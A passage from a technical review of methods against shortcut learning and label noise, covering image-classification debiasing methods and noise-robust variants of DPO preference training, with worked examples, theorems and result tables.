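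The third test was to predict how long patients stay in intensive care, using hospital records from MIMIC-IV. Hong and colleagues added ten artificial variables derived from the length of stay, and these shortcuts were hard to remove. The researchers counted a genuine variable as a known concept if its correlation with the length of stay was above 0.1. Correlation is a poor substitute for expert knowledge of causes, so this dataset is a weak test of penalties that depend on such knowledge.

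Across the experiments, the penalties seldom suppressed known concepts but often did suppress unknown ones. In the cow example, if a developer lists only the camel's hump as a known concept, L1 might remove the shape of the legs and keep the sand.

### Detecting shortcuts without labels

Developers often don't know what the shortcut is, so several recent methods try to infer it from the network's behaviour. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for features shared by examples of different classes that receive the same prediction. If a network classifies both a camel on sand and a cow on sand as "camel", any feature it represents in both images is a candidate shortcut.

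The method takes a trained network and a set of photographs it has not seen. A frozen feature extractor turns each photograph into a vector $v$. The detector then learns a small number of directions, the columns of a matrix $M$, and projects each vector onto the space they span:

$$Pv = M(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top v$$

Training chooses $M$ so that the network's last layer makes the same prediction from the projected vector alone as from the original vector, whether or not that prediction is correct. A second term, $\eta\|Pv-v\|^2$, keeps the projection close to the original vector. The projected vectors serve as the estimated shortcut, so nobody has to name it. Zheng and colleagues point out that a direction can also represent something a group label could hardly describe, such as reliance on particular pixels.

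They then retrain only the last layer, minimising

$$\lambda\,\frac{L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{shortcut}}}$$

The numerator is the loss on the full vectors, and the denominator is the loss on the projections. The ratio falls if the network predicts well from the whole photograph but badly from the shortcut alone. λ is a constant that multiplies the whole ratio, so it does not move the minimum. It mainly changes the size of the training steps, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as setting the strength of the regularisation.

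The table gives accuracies for ordinary training, for ShortcutProbe, and for the best of three other methods that also had no group labels and used the same held-out data. In CelebA, the model predicts hair colour, and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, it predicts whether a comment is toxic, and the shortcut is references to identity groups.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, best other method | Worst group, ShortcutProbe | Average, ordinary → ShortcutProbe |
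|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% | 93.3% → 95.0% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 77.8% | 83.4% | 95.2% → 91.4% |
| CheXpert X-rays | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% | 90.8% → 79.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 82.2% → 82.6% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% | 76.6% | 79.9% | 92.2% → 88.5% |

ShortcutProbe had the highest worst-group accuracy on all five datasets, but average accuracy fell on three of them, by almost 12 points on the X-ray dataset. On NICO, where the test images show animals in contexts absent from training, it raised average accuracy from 75.9% to 90.5%.

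It is less certain that the improvement comes from the detector. On Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer on the held-out photographs came within half a point of ShortcutProbe. In a test on the X-rays, the regularisation still helped when Zheng and colleagues used a random, untrained detector. The held-out data clearly matters, because on Waterbirds the method barely improved on ordinary training when they drew its examples from the training set instead. The network had already fitted most of those examples correctly, so they revealed few of its mistakes.

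Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses this memorisation to find the exceptions to a shortcut. A network that has fitted all its training photographs classifies the ordinary ones by a shared rule and the exceptions by details specific to each. A small fixed disturbance of the input should therefore change its prediction more often for a cow on sand than for a cow on grass. The test takes two passes through the network per photograph and requires no group labels. Rebalancing Waterbirds with the exceptions found this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. The method thus achieved about four-fifths of the gain from knowing the groups, at least on the dataset researchers most often use to test such methods.

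Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found that common scores for an example's difficulty mostly reflect whether it contains the shortcut rather than how hard the relevant feature is to recognise. They score these two properties separately and select informative examples both with and without the shortcut. An ordinary network trained on their selection outperformed leading methods for countering shortcuts, using as little as 10% of the original data.

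Most of these methods give the developer a list of examples or a direction in a vector space, neither of which explains what the network relied on. *UNMASK* instead describes shortcuts in text classifiers as logical rules that people can read. A developer can check whether a rule is irrelevant to the task, then use it as a group label for Group DRO or as input to another method.

Choosing the settings is also difficult, because a validation set with the same bias as the training data favours models that use the shortcut. *SAGE* (2026) addresses this without anyone having to identify the shortcut. It divides each class into clusters, trains an image generator on them, and produces additional training images and a balanced validation set.

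## Each method on the other's problem

The evidence for label smoothing comes mostly from labels with random errors, while most shortcut methods assume that the labels are right. Real data can contain both wrong labels and shortcuts. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) found ImageNet classes that networks recognise less well when the usual background cues are present. Many of the images responsible had wrong labels or showed several objects.

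### Why smoothing favours a constant background

The smoothed loss is lowest when the correct class's logit leads the others by a specific amount, which is 2.94 with two classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1. The model that minimises this loss therefore gives the same output for every photograph in a class, and a linear model can do this most easily with a feature that doesn't vary within the class.

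Suppose the background gives a signal of 1 towards the right class in every photograph, while the animal gives 2 when it is far away and 6 when it is close. A linear model multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. The animal is always the stronger signal, but the model can get a lead of exactly 2.94 on every photograph only by giving the background a weight of 2.94 and the animal a weight of 0. If the animals swap backgrounds, this model gets every photograph wrong with 95% confidence.

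Ordinary cross-entropy with weight decay gives a very different solution. A larger lead always lowers this loss, and a unit of weight on the animal increases the lead at least twice as much as a unit on the background. The animal's weight therefore ends up at least twice the background's, and the model still classifies correctly when the backgrounds are swapped.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, proved a general version for linear models with two classes. They divide the features into a low-variance group, such as a fixed background, and a high-variance group, such as the object. Their theorem assumes that the low-variance features carry some information about the class on average, and that the high-variance features vary in every direction. For any smoothing rate strictly between 0 and 1, the best weights then satisfy

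$$\|w_{\text{high}}\| < O\big(\|\Sigma_{\text{low}}\|\big)$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{low}}$ is the covariance matrix of the low-variance features after flipping their signs for one of the classes. As these features become constant, the weight on the object goes to zero. (The printed proof supports only a bound proportional to the square root of $\|\Sigma_{\text{low}}\|$, but that goes to zero as well.) They prove the same for Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

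The result for weight decay requires a stronger assumption: for every direction in the low-variance features, some direction in the high-variance features must separate every example by a larger margin. At least half of the squared weight then falls on the high-variance features. This also holds without weight decay for the maximum-margin solution, which gradient descent approaches if training continues long enough.

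The result for other models, including deep networks, is weaker. If $g(X)$ is the vector of output probabilities and $\pi_y$ the share of class $y$, then

$$L_{\text{smoothing}}(g) \ge L_{\min} + C\sum_y \pi_y\,\mathrm{Var}\big(g(X)\mid y\big)$$

for some positive constant $C$. A model with a nearly minimal loss must therefore give similar outputs within each class, but the inequality does not determine which features it uses. A deep network could recognise animals at any distance and always answer with 95% confidence, which also minimises the loss. The linear model cannot do that, because its output grows with the animal's signal.

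Developers often use smoothing and weight decay together, and the outcome depends on their relative strengths. In the example above, adding 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the smoothed loss brings both weights to about 0.5. The model then correctly classifies every animal shown on the wrong background. With a penalty one tenth as strong, it again misclassifies the distant animals.

### One pixel and ten faint colours

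Chidambaram and Ge first tested the theory with logistic regression on two classes at a time. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images of aeroplanes and cars, and 1,000 CIFAR-100 images of apples and aquarium fish. In every training image, they set the red value of the top-left pixel to 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They left the test images unchanged, so a model that relied on this pixel would fail.

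The experiment covered 20 smoothing rates from 0 to 0.75 and 20 strengths of weight decay from 0 to 0.1, with results averaged over five runs for each. Test error was high at every smoothing rate because the models had learned to use little besides the altered pixel. It was much lower with any nonzero weight decay.

The second experiment used all ten MNIST digits and a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. Each digit had its own faint background colour in training, and the digits swapped colours in the test set. Smoothing again had high test error throughout, and weight decay did much better.

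These experiments show that smoothing at any usual rate fails to prevent reliance on such a shortcut. They do not show that smoothing makes a model worse. Both ranges started at zero, which means ordinary training without weight decay, and from Chidambaram and Ge's description that did badly too.

They are also a favourable test for weight decay. A signal of 0.1 needs a weight of 29.4 to produce a lead of 2.94, and weight decay penalises such a large weight heavily. In the MNIST experiment, Chidambaram and Ge kept the colour values at 16 or below and note that weight decay needed this to succeed, whereas smoothing would have failed anyway. A brightly coloured background would need only small weights. The previous section's example, in which weight decay moved weight onto a shortcut, is another reason not to treat weight decay as a general remedy. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge that their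 models were small and leave larger tests to future work.

The photographs labelled by their background come close to the theorem's conditions, because the background is constant for each label. A model that uses only the background can match every smoothed target exactly, which gives the lowest possible loss, 0.199. A model that uses only shape, without memorising exceptions, cannot get below 0.314. Under ordinary cross-entropy, these losses are 0 and 0.199. Smoothing therefore reduces the advantage of using the background from 0.199 to 0.115.

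### Upweighting mistakes also upweights wrong labels

Several methods for countering shortcuts need no group labels because they use a first network's mistakes to find exceptions to the shortcut. Just Train Twice collects the training examples that the first network misclassifies and repeats them many times in the training data for a second. Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples on which a biased network has a high loss. Both methods treat a mistake as a sign that the example is an exception to the shortcut, but the example may just have a wrong label.

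If the first network judges by background and all labels are correct, its 50 mistakes are exactly the photographs the second network needs to train on. With 20% random flips, the first network's predictions differ from 230 labels. Only 40 of these belong to correctly labelled odd photographs, and the other 190 are wrong labels on ordinary ones. If the second network's training counts each of the 230 photographs $k$ times, the labels that match the animal's shape have a total weight of $760+40k$, and those that contradict it have $10+190k$. These are equal at $k=5$. Above that, a network that always names the wrong animal fits the weighted data better than one that always names the right animal.

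In *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, Oh et al. (2022) flipped labels at random in Waterbirds and CelebA and measured the effect on worst-group accuracy, which the table gives. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) estimates the missing group labels from a small annotated set, and entropy-based debiasing (END) is their own method.

| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | 10% | 30% | CelebA, no added noise | 10% | 30% |
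|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 62.9% | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 15.1% |
| SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 89.9% | 73.5% | 63.2% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

On Waterbirds with 30% noise, Just Train Twice had an average accuracy of 10.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This fits the calculation above, in which heavy weighting teaches the network the reverse of the right answer. Learning from Failure collapsed on CelebA at 10% noise but held up on Waterbirds, where it had improved little on ordinary training to begin with.

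END selects the examples on which the first network is least certain, rather than those it gets wrong. If the network has not memorised an example's label, the entropy of its prediction does not depend on that label. Oh and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the data as a whole. Wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples.

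To limit memorisation, the first network trains on the mean absolute error, $2-2p$, where $p$ is the probability of the given label. The gradient on that label's logit is $-2p(1-p)$. For a wrong label with $p=0.05$, this gradient has magnitude 0.095, compared with 0.95 under cross-entropy. Oh and colleagues also add the confidence penalty, because the network could otherwise be overconfident about the exceptions and END would miss them. The final network trains without the penalty. With 30% noise on Waterbirds, up to 30% of the selected examples came from the minority groups, which make up 5% of the data.

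Oh and colleagues also ran tests on data with natural errors, in this case laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins. On one dataset, repeating the highest-loss examples raised the worst group's squared error from 0.860 to 1.196. END lowered it from 0.860 to 0.785, but that drop was smaller than the variation between runs.

### When the groups are known

Group labels do not remove the problem, because a wrong class label also puts a photograph in the wrong group. Suppose 25 of the odd photographs show cows on sand. After 20% of the class labels are flipped at random, the group labelled "cow on sand" contains 20 real cows and 95 mislabelled camels. Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss, so much of its training would teach the network to classify camels as cows.

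*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods under random noise. AFR retrains a network's last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours, an approach from *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024). POTER is Jo and colleagues' own method. The figures are again worst-group accuracies.

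| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | 10% | 30% | CelebA, no added noise | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

Group DRO lost more than 34 points on both datasets, even though it had group labels for the whole training set and the other methods had them only for a validation set.

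Jo and colleagues then restricted the wrong labels to the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land. As the error rate in these groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. Once most labels in a neighbourhood are wrong, they outvote the correct ones. POTER still reached 78.3% at the 60% error rate. The labeller who judges by background is a more extreme case, who gets every label wrong in the minority groups and none wrong elsewhere.

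POTER compares the training set with a reference set made up mainly of validation examples from the minority groups. It uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. The cost of moving weight between two images is the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network, and weight can move only between images with the same label. For each training image $i$, the calculation yields a number $f_i$ that measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. The image's weight in training is

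$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. On Waterbirds without added noise, the two minority groups received average weights of 6.3 and 10.2, where 1 would be uniform. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" should get a low weight, because its features are far from those of real waterbirds on land. It shares their background, though, so this works only if the pretrained features distinguish the birds well.

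The method also needs a validation set with correct class and group labels, and most of its robustness may come from that set. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a similar result with a different way of calculating weights. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the data to be reweighted were wrong, as long as a separate target set had clean labels. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of that target set.

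Errors in the shortcut labels themselves may do less damage. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, estimates these labels from only ten expert-annotated examples per group. It still outperformed its baseline when 20% of those annotations were wrong. Corrupting the estimated labels afterwards reduced worst-group accuracy more than corrupting the annotations did, presumably because the estimates average over several annotated examples.

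### When random noise makes a shortcut more attractive

Random flips affect background and shape almost equally, but they can still tip the balance between them. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain this by counting what a network has to memorise. Let $n$ be the number of examples, γ the share in which the shortcut matches the true class, and η the flip rate. To fit every label, a network that uses the relevant feature must memorise $n\eta$ examples, and one that uses the shortcut must memorise $n(1-\gamma+(2\gamma-1)\eta)$. The difference is

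$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

In the photograph example, this is how much better shape predicts the labels than background does. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces that lead from 50 to 30, and flipping 40% reduces it to 10.

Their theorem applies this count to linear classifiers with far more features than examples. Most of these features are irrelevant but allow the classifier to memorise, and each memorised example adds about $C$ to the squared size of the weights. Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data. The solution based on the shortcut is therefore smaller if

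$$\|w_{\text{relevant}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

where the left-hand side is the extra weight needed to use the relevant feature instead of the shortcut. Noise lowers the threshold on the right and more data raises it. If the shortcut is as hard to use as the relevant feature, the left-hand side is zero and no flip rate below one half can satisfy the condition.

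In a simulation with 1,000 examples and a shortcut that was right 99% of the time, the classifier was almost perfect on the minority groups when the labels were clean. Label noise raised its error on these groups much more than on the majority, and more data reduced the error on both. Qiao and Low suggest that weight decay may not help here, since the solution with the smallest weights uses the shortcut. By contrast, using Chidambaram and Ge's faint pixel required a very large weight.

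Some methods aimed at shortcuts resist memorisation, partly because they limit confidence. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses training data from several environments, such as different farms. Its penalty is positive whenever rescaling all the logits would lower the loss in some environment, so it penalises the kind of miscalibration that temperature scaling corrects. V-REx penalises differences in average loss between environments.

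Qiao and Low derive IRM's gradient for a single example. By their formula, IRM with a penalty strength of 100 reverses the ordinary gradient while the given label's probability is between about 50% and 78%, a range the network would have to cross to memorise the label. In coloured MNIST, IRM and V-REx memorised fewer wrong labels than ordinary training and did much better on test data as noise increased. Group DRO did almost as well, but it memorised the noise when trained four times as long.

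The advantage disappeared on photographs. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after adding 10% noise. In the "groups" columns, all methods could use the exact groups. In the "environments" columns, they had only two mixed environments with different shares of minority examples.

| Method | Waterbirds, groups | Waterbirds, environments | CelebA, groups | CelebA, environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
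| Ordinary loss, balanced | 86.7% → 61.4% | 81.5% → 64.6% | 88.1% → 63.1% | 71.7% → 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 84.9% → 61.9% | 82.6% → 65.6% | 87.6% → 63.0% | 71.9% → 61.7% |
| IRM | 87.0% → 58.8% | 78.5% → 63.3% | 88.0% → 59.3% | 75.4% → 62.4% |
| V-REx | 87.4% → 59.2% | 78.3% → 66.6% | 89.3% → 60.2% | 73.9% → 69.9% |

Noise hurt every method, and none had a consistent advantage over the ordinary loss. Qiao and Low offer several explanations. Pretrained networks need less training and so memorise less. The two environments differed by less than two percentage points in how often the shortcut held, so IRM and V-REx had little variation to exploit. Gender in CelebA may also be no easier to recognise than hair colour, in which case the theorem's condition would not hold.

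Label noise lowers accuracy in general, so a fall in worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network relies more on the shortcut. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with ordinary training, 30% random noise lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.2% to 85.8% but left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, so the gap between them shrank from 46.5 points to 37.3. The gap also shrank slightly on Waterbirds.

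There is also a theoretical case in which a model can fit wrong labels without harming the minority. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, study a linear classifier with the loss

$$\omega_g\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta_g\,y f(x)+\iota_g}\big)$$

where $y$ is +1 or −1, $f(x)$ is the model's output, and $\omega_g$, $\Delta_g$ and $\iota_g$ are settings for group $g$. They set $\Delta_g$ roughly equal to the group's share of the data. For the 950 ordinary and 50 odd photographs, that gives 0.95 and 0.05. With enough features, training then brings $yf(x)$ to values proportional to $1/\Delta_g$, which makes the odd photographs' lead 19 times as large.

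Behnia and colleagues prove that this loss can give low worst-group error even when the groups are extremely unequal, and extend the result to noisy labels that the model fits perfectly. The guarantee requires groups that are known during training, a relevant feature at least as strong as the shortcut, and many more features than examples.

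## Noisy preferences and length bias in language model training

After a language model has learned to follow instructions, developers often train it further on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. The annotator, a person or another model, may reverse some labels at random. Annotators may also favour longer answers regardless of quality, which is a systematic error that makes length a shortcut. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found noise levels of 20% to 40% in preference data.

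### From pairs to a loss

A reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt a score $r(y)$. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that annotators prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the softmax for two classes, with the rewards as logits. Training a reward model is therefore ordinary classification, and the difference between the rewards, called the margin, plays the part of the cow logit's lead over the camel logit. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called PPO, to train the language model to write answers with high rewards. A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to a reference copy from before this stage. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the confidence penalty.)

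Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. If $\pi$ is the model that best balances reward against that penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy, each answer's reward equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels within a pair, so the language model's own probabilities give the margin:

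$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},\qquad L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m)$$

Like cross-entropy with a one-hot label, this loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

### Conservative and robust DPO

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, is label smoothing for preference pairs. It adds the loss on the pair as labelled to the loss on its reverse, with weights 1 − ε and ε:

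$$L_{\text{conservative}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

With ε = 0.1, the preferred answer has a target probability of 0.9, and the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. The weight ε is half the smoothing rate used for classifiers, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to a rate of 0.2.

If β is also 0.1, a margin of 2.2 means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the other by $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. This requires only a small change per token, because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens. If each answer has 200 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of every token in the preferred answer by between 5% and 6% and lower the probability of every token in the other by about as much.

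Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that the conservative loss is biased. Its average over random flips differs from the loss on the correct labels. Their own version subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.1, the weights are 1.125 on the pair as labelled and −0.125 on its reverse. This is backward loss correction for two classes, which is the same as negative label smoothing at a rate of −0.25. It removes the bias from label noise if 10% of the labels are reversed.

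The table shows how strongly one pair pushes the margin towards its label when ε is 0.1.

| Probability of the labelled answer | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.850 | 1.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.090 | 0.135 |

The three columns differ by constants. Whether the label is right or wrong, conservative DPO subtracts ε from the ordinary push and robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). Robust DPO therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction on reversed pairs, but Chowdhury and colleagues argue that it moves faster in the right direction on average because correct pairs outnumber reversed ones. But its push never drops below 0.125, so, like negative smoothing, it does not limit the gain from memorising individual pairs.

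Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a limit on the error for a simplified class of language models. To reach a given accuracy, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with correct labels. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of the labels are reversed, and 25 times as many if 40% are. The proof assumes that every pair has the same chance of reversal and that the developer knows that chance.

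### A smaller margin changes what the model writes

Label smoothing mostly affects a classifier's confidence. In DPO, it also directly affects the text the language model generates, because it shrinks the margin, which determines how far the model moves from its reference copy.

Suppose one answer in each pair is clearly better, 40% of the labels are reversed at random, and the model learns only the average over many similar pairs. The conservative and robust losses both use ε = 0.4, and β is 0.1.

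| Loss | Probability of the better answer at the optimum | Margin | Odds of the better answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.60 | 0.41 | 58 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.52 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| Robust DPO | 1.00 | unlimited | unlimited |

All three losses rank the better answer first, but a model trained with the conservative loss would write almost as it did before training. A developer could compensate by lowering β, which lets a small margin produce a larger change in the text. Comparing the losses at the same β therefore puts conservative DPO at a disadvantage.

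### Film reviews with reversed labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on a task in which they knew the correct labels. GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews from IMDb in a positive tone, and a separate sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, reversed 40% of the labels at random and trained on 10,000 pairs. They also used the smoothed and robust losses to train reward models for PPO. The table gives the mean true reward of the final models' reviews.

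| Labels and loss | Direct training (DPO) | Reward model, then PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% reversed, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% reversed, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% reversed, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The robust loss did best both in DPO and in training a reward model for PPO. Label smoothing helped the reward model but not DPO. This may be because a reward model is a classifier whose ranking of answers survives smoothing, and PPO can then search for highly ranked answers. DPO has no second stage to make up for the small margins that smoothing produces.

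The gap between ordinary and conservative DPO is not very reliable, though. Ordinary DPO scored 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 1,000, and conservative DPO was ahead at one checkpoint. The experiment also suited robust DPO. Training lasted 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data, which left the model little time to memorise reversed labels.

In a second test, Chowdhury and colleagues used a public set of conversations that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. They added no noise to the labels, and nobody knew how many were already wrong. With Llama-2-7B, ordinary DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.8%, conservative DPO by 39.2% and robust DPO by 51.2%. They tried four values of ε for robust DPO and used the best, 0.1, for conservative DPO too, which might have done better if ε had been tuned for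 it separately.

### Soft labels: 73% against 83%

One result that looks especially bad for smoothing comes from a version of conservative DPO that in effect gave each pair its own ε. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model trained with this version on data with 10% of the labels reversed won 73.4% of comparisons, against 83.0% for ordinary DPO. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, estimated for each pair the probability that one answer was better, and training used this soft label as the target.

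The task was to write step-by-step plans for everyday goals, such as seeing a film. PaLM 2-L also judged each plan by comparing it with one PaLM 2-L had written. In a separate check, its judgements agreed with human judgements 81.3% of the time. The last column shows results for the study's own method.

| Labels reversed | DPO | Conservative DPO with soft labels | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
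| None added | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

Conservative DPO was already 7 points behind without any reversed labels, so most of the 10-point gap was not due to the added noise, which widened it slightly. Each setting had only one training run.

The study attributes the gap to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing text. Averaged over three sets of test pairs, conservative DPO predicted the preferred answer most accurately. Ordinary DPO was right on 94.0% of pairs similar to its training data but on only 61.6% of pairs that included an answer from GPT-4, yet it wrote better plans than conservative DPO. This agrees with the margin calculation above. Many of the soft labels lay between 0.7 and 0.9, so conservative DPO aimed for small margins, whereas ordinary DPO rounded each label to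 a definite preference and kept widening the margin.

Geometric DPO multiplies the margin by $2\hat p-1$, where $\hat p$ is the soft label:

$$L_{\text{geometric}}=-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,m\big)$$

Under geometric DPO, a pair with $\hat p=0.5$ has no influence, while conservative DPO uses it to pull the margin back to zero. Geometric DPO gives uncertain pairs less weight, but its loss on any pair with $\hat p \neq 0.5$ still favours an ever larger margin. The comparison was not quite even, because geometric DPO used a β of 0.3, the best of several values tried, and conservative DPO used the standard 0.1. A lower β might have narrowed the gap.

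Conservative DPO beat ordinary DPO by 1 to 2 points in one of the study's tests, in which a single model was trained on preferences for both helpful and harmless answers. These two aims often conflict, and label smoothing may help when the labels reflect conflicting aims.

### Finding the wrong labels

A loss with one fixed ε treats every pair as equally likely to be mislabelled. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead looked for doubtful pairs by training several reward models on the same data and measuring how strongly the models together supported each label. Smoothing was useful once they had identified the noisy pairs this way. They also tried reversing suspect labels and adding a required margin that varied by pair.

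Liang and colleagues search for wrong labels with the model they are training. Their method, ROPO, starts from a loss that limits the influence of pairs the model strongly disagrees with:

$$L_{\text{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big(-\log\sigma(m)+\alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big)$$

The second term is one minus the probability of the labelled answer, which is half the mean absolute error that Oh and colleagues used to limit memorisation. The main experiments set α to 14. At that value, a pair whose labelled answer has a probability of 0.05 pushes the margin with a strength of 0.40, compared with 0.95 in DPO. The push is strongest, at 1.0, when the model is nearly undecided.

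ROPO then removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and resumes training. To avoid losing their prompts, it has the model write three new answers to each, pairs them with the two original answers and always labels the new answer as the worse one. It adds the pair with the lowest loss to the training data. On a dataset of Reddit post summaries, reversed pairs made up 60% of those with the highest loss under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO.

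The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a trained Mistral-7B model's answers to reference answers. Liang and colleagues used the Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, and reversed up to 40% of the labels.

| Method | UltraFeedback, none added | 20% | 40% | Reddit, none added | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
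| Conservative DPO | 76.3% | 63.6% | 58.9% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 49.4% |
| Robust DPO | 87.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% | 62.4% | 54.4% | 52.6% |
| ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |

The results for conservative DPO may not reflect the actual method. Liang and colleagues give its loss with the two weights swapped, applying ε to the pair as labelled and 1 − ε to its reverse. Since they kept ε below one half, this loss would teach the model to prefer the answers that annotators rejected. The error may not have affected their experiments, but a proof in their appendix uses the same formula.

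Robust DPO performed much worse here than on the film reviews. Across two models and three datasets, it beat ordinary DPO in all six combinations when 40% of the labels were reversed, in three when 20% were reversed, and in none without added noise. Subtracting the reversed loss seems worthwhile mainly when many labels are wrong.

ROPO was ahead in every combination, but part of its advantage probably doesn't come from resistance to noise. On the Reddit summaries, it led DPO by 16 points even with no labels reversed. Liang and colleagues infer that the original data contains many errors, but ROPO also trains on new pairs that the other methods never see. They call filtering the most effective part of the method, but their breakdown on UltraFeedback does not support this. With 40% of the labels reversed, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering raised it to 88.1%, and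 the new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%.

### Why smoothing leaves a preference for length

Now suppose that annotators respond to both quality and length. Being better adds 1 to an answer's margin, and being 100 tokens longer adds 1.5. If the better answer is also 100 tokens longer, its margin is 2.5 and annotators choose it 92% of the time. If it is 100 tokens shorter, its margin is −0.5 and they choose it only 38% of the time.

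A model that learns one weight for quality and one for length can reproduce these labels exactly. The next table shows what it learns with unlimited data.

| Loss | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Chance that a better but shorter answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.00 | 1.50 | 38% |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.05 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 39% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.05 | 1.48 | 2.04 | 36% |

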